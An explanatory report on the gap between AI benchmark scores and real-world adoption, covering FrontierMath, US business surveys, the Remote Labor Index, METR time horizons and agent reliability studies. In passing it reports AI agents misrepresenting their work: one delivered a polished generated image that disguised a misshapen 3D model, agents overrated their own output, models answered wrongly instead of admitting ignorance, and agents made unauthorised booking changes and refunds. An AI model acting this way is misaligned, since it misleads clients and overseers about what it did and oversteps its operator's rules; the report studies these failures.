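# Why AI systems that score well on tests are slow to take over real work: reliability, rare cases, perception and physical presence

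## The gap between test scores and useful work

AI systems now pass many of the hardest tests that specialists have written for them, yet businesses give them only a modest share of paid work. Explanations for this gap concern both the technology and the firms that buy it. The technical explanations are that the systems are not reliable enough, that they fail on unusual cases that tests miss, that they perceive the world poorly, and that most of them have no body to act in it.

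In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, the flagship system of the US company OpenAI, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But in July about 22% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in any part of their business. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37% of the 1,719 people the consultancy McKinsey surveyed across many industries in May and June credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's earnings, about the same share as a year before.

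The latest test score and Census share are both slightly higher. GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI system, scored 100% when Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, tested it on September 29, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects such results. The Census share reached 25.0% in the two weeks to November 1, according to the survey results Kent Applied compiled for *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026).

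### What a test score measures

A model, such as GPT-6 Astra, is a program that takes in text or images and produces output. It learns its abilities from large amounts of data, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Deployment is the use of a system in actual work, where its output has consequences.

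FrontierMath shows how much a benchmark's designers have to settle in advance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* sets out the rules for the 43 problems in Tier 4. The model may reason and run Python code, up to a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It then submits a short program that returns its answer, and it earns one point if the answer is correct and zero if it is wrong or missing. A typical problem in the wider FrontierMath collection takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Even with this much care, Epoch had to correct errors in 42% of the collection's problems in June 2026. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, also has exclusive access to part of it.

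Very little paid work arrives in this form. Somebody has to work out what the client wants, find the files, and notice when the result is wrong, and somebody bears the consequences if the error is missed. An average score also doesn't show whether a system would solve the same problems again. An earlier post, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, on the 48 problems that the set then contained. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run, but only four in both. One run used OpenAI's web application and the other used Epoch's own test software, which may account for some of the difference.

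Scores also depend on the choice of benchmark. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 97.6% in mathematics, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which the company lists under professional work, and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scores 72.6% with credit for partly finished tasks. A model that leads in one field can also trail in another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee places Astra behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. The lower scores on tests that look more like office work partly explain why AI is slower to take over real work than the headline figures suggest. Astra still improved on OpenAI's previous main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 18.1% on AutomationBench.

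### How much firms use AI

The Census figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses in six panels, each reporting every 12 weeks (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). Respondents report whether their business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. This is a low bar, because one employee drafting one advertisement with a chatbot is enough for a yes if the person filling in the form knows about it.

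The Census Bureau has changed the wording of its question about AI use twice (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and then it broadened the question. About 12% of firms with 250 or more employees said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the broader one by February 2026, but nobody can tell how much of the difference is real growth. In October 2026, an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", with a note giving the old name. In the first results under the new name, "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share saying yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2% (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*). No one has shown that the new name caused the rise in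 "do not know" answers, but comparisons between results from before and after the name change need some caution.

Between those two breaks, the share rose by about half a percentage point a month from November 2025 to late July 2026, and by more than a point a month from then until early October. Willison puts use at an average of 40.7% over the six surveys to early October among firms with 250 or more employees, against 23.3% among those with one to four. Because large firms employ so many people, the share is higher when firms are weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when weighted by employment.

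Other counts are higher still because they measure different things in different groups. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of individuals about their own work. Inc. Russia reports payment records from Ramp, a US financial platform. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had attended the bank's small-business programme.

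| Source | Who is counted | What counts as use | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, via Kent Applied | US businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% | to November 1, 2026 |
| Allen | Individuals in the US | Generative AI for work | about 41% | November 2025 |
| Inc. Russia | More than 85,000 US companies on Ramp | Paying for an AI service | 56.8% | October 2026 |
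| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms of nearly 6,000 executives | Active use of AI | 69% | published February 2026 |
| The Tribune | 2,473 alumni of the Goldman Sachs programme | Use of AI in the business | 86% | August 2026 |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 respondents to McKinsey | Regular use in at least one function | nearly 90% | May–June 2026 |

The higher figures are less impressive than they look, because they evidently include companies with only a cheap subscription as well as companies rebuilt around AI. The median company in Ramp's records spends $16.32 per employee a month on AI, while the median among the top 1% of spenders is $10,200. Executives in the four-country survey use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Among the Goldman Sachs alumni who use AI, 18% say they have fully integrated it into their core operations.

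Fewer respondents report effects on earnings than report using AI. In McKinsey's survey, the share reporting any positive effect on EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes), however small, stayed flat at 37%. The share of "high performers", who attribute at least 5% of EBIT to AI and call its impact significant, also stayed at about 6%, so there is little sign of growing gains among firms that were already benefiting. Meanwhile, 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. All of these findings are self-reported, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, so the gap between personal and company gains may be smaller than it appears.

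The surveys also predate Astra. McKinsey closed its survey on June 8, about three months before OpenAI released the model, and the Census figure is from July. Both surveys show what firms had managed to do with older models, so comparing them with September's test scores makes the gap look somewhat wider than it was at any one moment.

### Three reasons for slow deployment

A firm may keep a task with its staff because no AI system can do it, or because a system can do it but fails so often or so unpredictably that checking and repairing its work uses up the saving. A third possible reason is that a system does the work well but the firm has not reorganised to use it. For example, the records are in several databases, the approval procedure was written for human authors, and nobody has the authority to change either. The first two reasons, which are limits of the technology rather than of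 the firm, are the ones discussed here.

Many people in business think reorganisation is now the main obstacle, and they have some evidence. In a McKinsey survey, nearly three-quarters of high performers had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. One of the survey's authors writes that the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026) reports on a Deloitte survey of 3,500 business leaders, in which 81% said that AI had sped up decisions and execution, but only 25% used it to transform their operations. It adds that in some organisations, employees worked faster but still went through the old approval procedures.

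This evidence is weaker than it looks. There are only 92 high performers, and causation could easily run the other way, since a sensible firm redesigns a workflow around AI after seeing that the AI can do the work. McKinsey and Deloitte also sell advice on reorganisation.

Adoption data cannot show why AI is slow to take over work, because the same behaviour fits more than one reason. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica (2026) reviews agents used by banks, utilities and other companies, and warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. He reports that DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, but keeps people responsible for the final analysis. That human step could be an old habit or a sound response to the agents' errors, and a survey would count DBS as a user either way. The energy consultancy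 Wood Mackenzie found that 88% of its AI trial projects had never reached widespread deployment, which is consistent with all three reasons.

The reasons also overlap. The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent roughly two years consolidating customer records and replacing fragmented systems before it launched an agent to answer fans. A human employee can cope with messy records by asking a colleague or noticing that two entries refer to the same person. If an agent needs clean records to do the same job, part of that two-year reorganisation made up for the agent's weakness, and a better agent would need less preparation. Lorica notes that AI has also begun to help clean records.

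In late 2025, over 20% of US businesses expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. So most firms without AI are not struggling to install it; they had no plans to use it. The figures also don't show whether those firms doubt the technology or fear the disruption of adopting it. A cleaner method is to leave firms out, give an agent a complete piece of paid work and judge the result, as the Remote Labor Index does with freelance projects.

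### The case for a lasting gap

One could accept all these figures and still expect the gap to close on its own as models improve. The argument that it will last, even while test scores keep rising, rests on four claims:

1. Useful work demands more reliability than tests measure.
2. The failures that remain are varied, and costly to remove.
3. Perception and physical skill improve more slowly than text and code.
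4. Steps left to people limit the value of all the others.

None of these claims is obviously true, and anyone who forecasts that AI will soon take over most paid work has to reject or discount at least one.

The claim about reliability is that jobs demand more of it than tests do. A model that gets 90% of a hard test right is impressive, but a payroll clerk who gets 90% of the payslips right will not keep the job. Overall scores can also rise much faster than trustworthiness. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) places the newer model one point below Astra on its general index, yet gives it a hallucination rate of 54% on a test of factual knowledge, down from 60% for the previous version. This means that, of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 54% instead of admitting that it didn't know. The claim would lose its force if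 consistency and candour improved as fast as average scores.

One explanation for the remaining failures is that developers fix the common ones first, which leaves a long tail of situations that are each rare but together make up a real share of what a system must handle. Fixing any one of them then helps very little. Whether the long tail is a serious obstacle depends on how far training on one kind of case carries over to others. Broad training might remove thousands of rare failures at once, or each might need its own examples, which would be very expensive. Astra's gains do not settle the question, because OpenAI attributes its progress on complex work tasks partly to "targeted training for professional environments", which leaves open how it would do in a workplace that nobody had trained it for.

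Adoption figures offer weak evidence that the need for perception and physical skill slows the use of AI. Information, finance and professional services lead in AI use, while agriculture, transport and construction lag, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on national Census data. But a building firm also has less paperwork to give a chatbot. Some results suggest that perception is becoming less of a barrier. On a test of transcribing printed string quartets, where 1 is a perfect score, OpenAI reports a rise from 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.84 for Astra. Perception and physical skill may well need to be assessed separately, since learning to read sheet music doesn't bring a model closer to handling a violin.

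The steps left to people limit how much time automation can save. Trane Technologies connected an agent to live data from heating and cooling equipment, and in the company's own test, which Lorica cites, the agent cut a diagnosis from 20 minutes to about 20 seconds. If the technician's whole visit lasts two hours, most of it spent travelling and replacing parts, this shortens the visit by about a sixth, and making the diagnosis even faster would save almost nothing more. This calculation assumes that the rest of the job stays the same, but a firm that can diagnose faults in seconds might check every machine every night and send out fewer technicians. The value of faster diagnosis would then depend on how much the firm is willing to change the rest of the job.

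## How AI agents do on real paid work

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of 240 projects that human professionals have already completed, including product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analyses. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. Most projects came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Together, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000 (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took over 100 hours.

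In paid work, the agent receives a client's brief and a folder of input files and must deliver finished work in the form the client wanted, such as a 3D model, a video or a spreadsheet. On FrontierMath, by contrast, a computer can check the answer.

### How people judge the work

Trained workers and subject experts compare each deliverable with the one the professional produced. They score it 1 if a reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work, 2 if a client would accept it and it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version, and 3 if it is also better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a deliverable could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. People still do the judging because, for two newer models, the Center's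 automated judge passed two to three times as many projects as the human judges did.

The human judges agree with one another more than 94% of the time, but nearly every deliverable fails, so most of the agreement is about failures. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate will be better evidence that the judging is reliable as agents start to pass more often.

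The automation rate gives no credit for partial work. A floor plan that a freelancer could correct in ten minutes counts the same as an empty folder, so agents may save people more time than the rate suggests. The rate also gives a cheap logo the same weight as an expensive animation. To take account of money, Mazeika and colleagues define a second measure, "autoflation", which is the percentage fall in the cost of the whole bundle of projects when a buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each one:

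autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful costs ÷ sum of the human costs)

Suppose a bundle contains a $200 project and an $800 project, and an agent can complete only the first, for $50. The automation rate is 50%, but the cost of the bundle falls from $1,000 to $850, so autoflation is only 15%. If agents succeed mainly on cheap projects, the automation rate will overstate how much money they save.

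### From 2.5% to a reported 41.3%

Manus was the best agent at the release, completing 2.5% of the projects. UNU's *Beyond the Hype* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 2.1% and GPT-5 at 1.7%, although both were among the strongest models of the time. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added three newer models. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of the three, at 15.8%. According to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article from Welingelichte Kringen, Fable 5.2 led the November 10 ranking with 41.3%. The project counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

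| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | October 2025 | Mazeika and colleagues; UNU |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | July 2026 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | July 2026 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | July 2026 | Center for AI Safety |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 17.1% | 41 | November 2026 | Welingelichte Kringen |
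| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | November 2026 | Welingelichte Kringen |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | November 2026 | Welingelichte Kringen |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | November 2026 | Welingelichte Kringen |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | November 2026 | Welingelichte Kringen |

Sources differ slightly on Fable 5's score. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both give 16.1%, while the Center's post gives 15.8%. They may have used different denominators, since 38 successes would be 16.1% of 236 projects and 15.8% of the full set of 240, but this is only a guess from the arithmetic.

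Better test conditions probably account for part of the rise up to July. The Center ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, which are both scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools over many steps). It added a tool for viewing a screen, clicking and typing, and gave each agent a Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor if needed. A second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client might, and the first revised it until the reviewer found nothing more to fix or the budget ran out. The Center found this review and revision especially useful because agents tended to overrate their own work.

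It introduced these conditions along with the new models, and compared the results with older models' scores from earlier set-ups. The previous leader, Opus 4.6, had scored 4.17% in a different scaffold. These results don't show how much Opus 4.6 would have gained from a reviewer and a better desktop.

The agents' budgets also differed. The limit was $50 a project for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token and would have reached a $50 limit on too many projects. If every attempt had used the full $150, Fable 5 would have cost about $950 for each project it completed successfully, compared with a median human price of $200. The actual cost was lower because most attempts finished under the limit, but a high automation rate still doesn't guarantee that an agent is cheaper than a human.

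The 41.3% score calls for more caution than the July results because it comes from a press account of the leaderboard that omits the budget size and the scaffold. The recent rise also depends heavily on Fable 5.2. Without it, the best score would have gone from 15.8% in July to 21.3% in November, which is still a quick rise but a much smaller one. GPT-6 Astra's 20.8% is perhaps more informative, because the same model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

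Welingelichte Kringen also reports that, according to the Center, the score doubles every three months. This fits the data reasonably well, since the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, just over four doublings, in a little over a year. But the trend can't last long, because at that rate the score would pass 100% by about March 2027. The Center added that AI may soon do all remote work faster and cheaper than people, but the leaderboard results can't confirm that forecast.

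### Which projects succeed, and what the test omits

According to Welingelichte Kringen, Scale AI found that agents do best at audio work (making sound effects, or separating a voice from music), images such as logos and advertisements, writing reports, and finding and organising data. It also found that they have most trouble with projects in which many files have to be consistent with each other, such as a 3D model of a house that must be right from every side.

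The July deliverables include examples of these failures. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and realistic renders in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs that held the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and renders of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture of the bathroom, which a client might have accepted if they looked at nothing else. But GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was misshapen and had no textures.

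The evidence on programming is mixed. Welingelichte Kringen lists it among the kinds of work that agents often get wrong, while the Center for AI Safety gives coding as an example of work that takes a person hours and current models minutes. Both may be true if agents write code quickly but often fail to deliver a complete product that a client would accept.

The benchmark covers a limited part of remote work. Its designers started with Upwork's 64 categories and kept 23. They excluded physical work such as local photography, work whose results take time to appear, such as search engine optimisation, and work that judges cannot easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. They also removed projects that required contact with other people, so an agent never has to ask a client what "modern but warm" means or adapt when the client changes his mind halfway through. They checked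 that each brief and its files contained enough information to complete the project, which most freelancers can't count on.

Because of these omissions, the 41.3% figure applies only to the projects included, not to remote work as a whole, let alone all work. The omissions probably make the agents' results look better, since the excluded projects require conversation, waiting or physical presence. Leaving out back-end programming may not have had this effect, because a program's behaviour there is often easier to test than its appearance.

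### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task can be before an AI model is likely to fail at it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. They measured each task's length by how long people took, and fitted a curve to find the length at which each model would succeed half the time. This is the model's 50% time horizon, which was about 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025.

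These times are how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish much sooner. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter because it requires the model to succeed more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. A firm that could tolerate failure on half its tasks could therefore give the model much longer tasks than a firm that could tolerate failure on only a fifth.

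METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that horizons across all economically valuable tasks would probably differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. The human times are for a new employee or contractor who doesn't yet know the project. Somebody who works on the same code every day could be much faster.

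METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days across models going back to GPT-2. But by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models could already do nearly all of the tasks in that larger set. Few tasks were left to show where the models' ability ended, so the measurements became very imprecise. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

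### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new set includes tasks that are more open-ended than those in the original set and tasks that would take people far longer. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot. That figure presumably describes recent models, since the doubling time for METR's full series was seven months.

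Models did worse when success depended on judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, which its own researchers are paid to do, and the researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. They have improved at evaluation design, and METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This rating is a little hard to reconcile with the researchers finding none of the designs useful, unless the bar is lower than real usefulness.

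The difference between the two kinds of task may come from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer at once, but people may not know for months whether they chose a good research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent speed-up on other benchmarks was also concentrated in programming and mathematics. Much paid work, though by no means all of it, also takes a long time to judge.

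METR's evidence on judgment is still thin. Designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments are unusual tasks. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fell short on them, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

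### How far to trust the horizons

METR's estimates depend on how long people take to complete tasks, which varies a lot from person to person. ErnestScribbler (2026) examines this weakness in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post of November 29 on the forum LessWrong. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact, which ignores the people who failed and the uncertainty of an average from only a few attempts. For tasks that no one completed, METR has to use a rough estimate.

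ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty throughout its calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less certain. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because people who gave up on a task would have needed longer than those who finished it.

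If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, the doubling time would not change, because it depends on the ratio between models' horizons. Recorded horizons of two hours for one model and four for a later one would really be one hour and two, so the later model's horizon would still be double the earlier one's. A percentage error that grew or shrank with task length would be more serious, because it would change that ratio. For example, if METR used especially skilled people for the hardest tasks, it would underestimate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and so understate the newest models' horizons. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

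In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes much further and argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects that METR used times from a small, unrepresentative group of people and that its tasks are artificial. METR acknowledges that a computer can score all of its original tasks, that none involves working with another agent, and that few penalize mistakes. The reanalysis partly answers the first objection, because errors in the human times hardly affect the trend if they are similar across tasks. It doesn't address the second, because even a precise measurement of artificial tasks would leave open how agents do on real ones.

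In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the time human experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. The Remote Labor Index, which includes how long each freelance project took the professional, does not show this pattern. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by human working time, the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Agents could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours.

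So a time horizon measured on software tasks cannot be applied to remote work in general. A long project may involve a lot of drawing or typing, which is easy for a machine, while a short one may require judging how music sounds. But the evidence is limited. GPT-5.5 succeeded on only about 15 projects and Fable 5 on about 38, so each group of projects contained few successes, and a slight fall in success rates on longer projects could easily have been missed. Most of the projects also took people hours, whereas METR's tasks include very short ones, and a wider range makes the effect of length easier to see. The Center accepts that the pattern may change as models improve.

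### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe how well agents do work that their own staff need done. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Agents may not always have worked alone on the tasks counted as successes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, in the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's November post describes agents completing tasks on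 their own, but OpenAI had changed its method by then, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses these data to challenge forecasts based on METR's graph. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that the company released with Gemini 4 Argon, and it covers a single period. Naam raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's data show, to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

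He then compared these results with what METR's tests would predict. METR had not measured all of the latest models, so he used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had measured, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. From this, he predicted horizons of roughly nine hours at OpenAI and six hours at Google, which were 33 and 41 times as long as those in his results.

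Some of this gap was to be expected, because METR's human times describe people who are new to a project. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's figures reflect experts' working times, and the full factor of ten applies, the unexplained gap shrinks from 33 or 41 times to about three or four, which would still matter a great deal to an employer. Naam's comparison also depends on a prediction from a general index, and that prediction may be wrong for the newest models.

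The tasks that staff hand to agents are not a random sample of their work. Researchers may choose tasks they expect an agent to manage, which would make agents look better than they are. Or they may give agents harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

OpenAI agrees with Naam about the direction of the gap. Newsroom America reports that the company found its models do less well on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set, and that people disagree about what this means. METR's study of Anthropic does little to settle the matter because its finding, as described in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), was that progress had very roughly doubled in pace on well-specified tests. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites Naam's chart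 as a reason to distrust extrapolations from benchmarks, but it supports the argument without testing it independently.

Naam's second and more important claim is that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If the horizon on real tasks doubled every four months, as it does on the benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would stay a delay of about 20 months. If it grows more slowly, the delay will keep increasing.

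OpenAI's figures for longer tasks do not clearly support Naam. In October, agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%). So the length of task they could complete at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Naam could still be right about the 80% horizon if agents have improved mainly on long tasks and their remaining failures on short ones are hard to eliminate.

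## Reliability and the length of a task

An agent that succeeds on 60% of its attempts may complete the same 60% of tasks every time, or it may complete each task about six times in ten. Its average score is the same in both cases. But in the first case, a firm can give the agent the tasks it always completes and leave the rest to staff. In the second, the firm has to check everything the agent does.

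Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four parts to capture differences like this. The researchers, who work at Princeton University, took the four from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency: the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness: it keeps working when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the request differently.
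- Predictability: its stated confidence helps the user tell when it is likely to be wrong.
- Safety: it rarely breaks its operator's rules, and does little harm when it does.

Two agents that each fail on a fifth of their tasks get the same benchmark score, even if one fails by putting files in the wrong folder and the other by deleting them.

### Measuring consistency

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. They calculated outcome consistency from p, the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the result over all tasks:

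outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

If an agent solves a task in all five runs, p is 1 and the consistency is 1. With four successes, p is 0.8 and the consistency is 0.6², or 0.36. With three, p is 0.6 and the consistency is 0.2², or 0.04, close to the zero that an even split would give. A task that the agent fails every time also scores 1, because the formula measures whether the runs agree, not whether they succeed. An early version of the paper used a formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its results, explains the mistake and the correction.

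Another common measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. With a 60% chance of success on each independent attempt, pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, while pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. A programmer with a good set of tests can run an agent five times and keep the attempt that passes, so pass@5 is the relevant figure. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds can't do this, because each refund is final.

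The choice of measure can change which model looks best. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. Opus 5.5 also earned full credit at least once in five runs on more tasks, 47 to Astra's 36. But Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.1's results varied most from run to run on the same task, but its overall score was the most stable of any model's because the variations cancelled out across tasks.

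### What the Princeton tests found

The Princeton study tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. Tau-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent talks to a customer and changes records in a database. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

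Besides the five identical runs, the team tried five paraphrases of each task. It also made tools fail with a probability of 20% and changed details such as field names and date formats. Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing. A language model checked the tau-bench transcripts for rule violations, such as changing a booking without authorisation.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on tau-bench and almost absent on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Consistency was one of the weak points. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, has an outcome consistency of 0.85, which, with five runs per task, means it both succeeded and failed on between 16% and 23% of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because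 a larger model knows more ways to attempt a task. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and the computing they used on the same task varied widely.

Newer models did break far fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. They were also better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But calibration alone isn't enough to tell which answers to check. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help a user find the 30% it failed. On tau-bench, newer models generally got better at giving higher confidence to successes than to failures, but this was not the case on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

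Most agents coped well with failing tools and altered formats, but several stumbled when the team merely reworded the instructions. They may have handled the faults well partly because the faults were mild. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a harsher test, comparing clean versions of tasks with versions that contain added hazards. The five models that did best on the clean versions fell from 92.9% to 46.3% on the hazardous ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of clean tasks in a single attempt, but only 44% of hazardous tasks even with four attempts at each. For every model that made four attempts, more of the lost tasks were ones it could no longer solve at all than ones it solved only some of the time. So part of what a firm experiences as unreliability is probably an inability to handle a messy environment, which running the agent again won't fix. GPT-6 Astra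 ranked fifth on the clean tasks and first on the hazardous ones, so rankings from clean tests may not hold in a real workplace.

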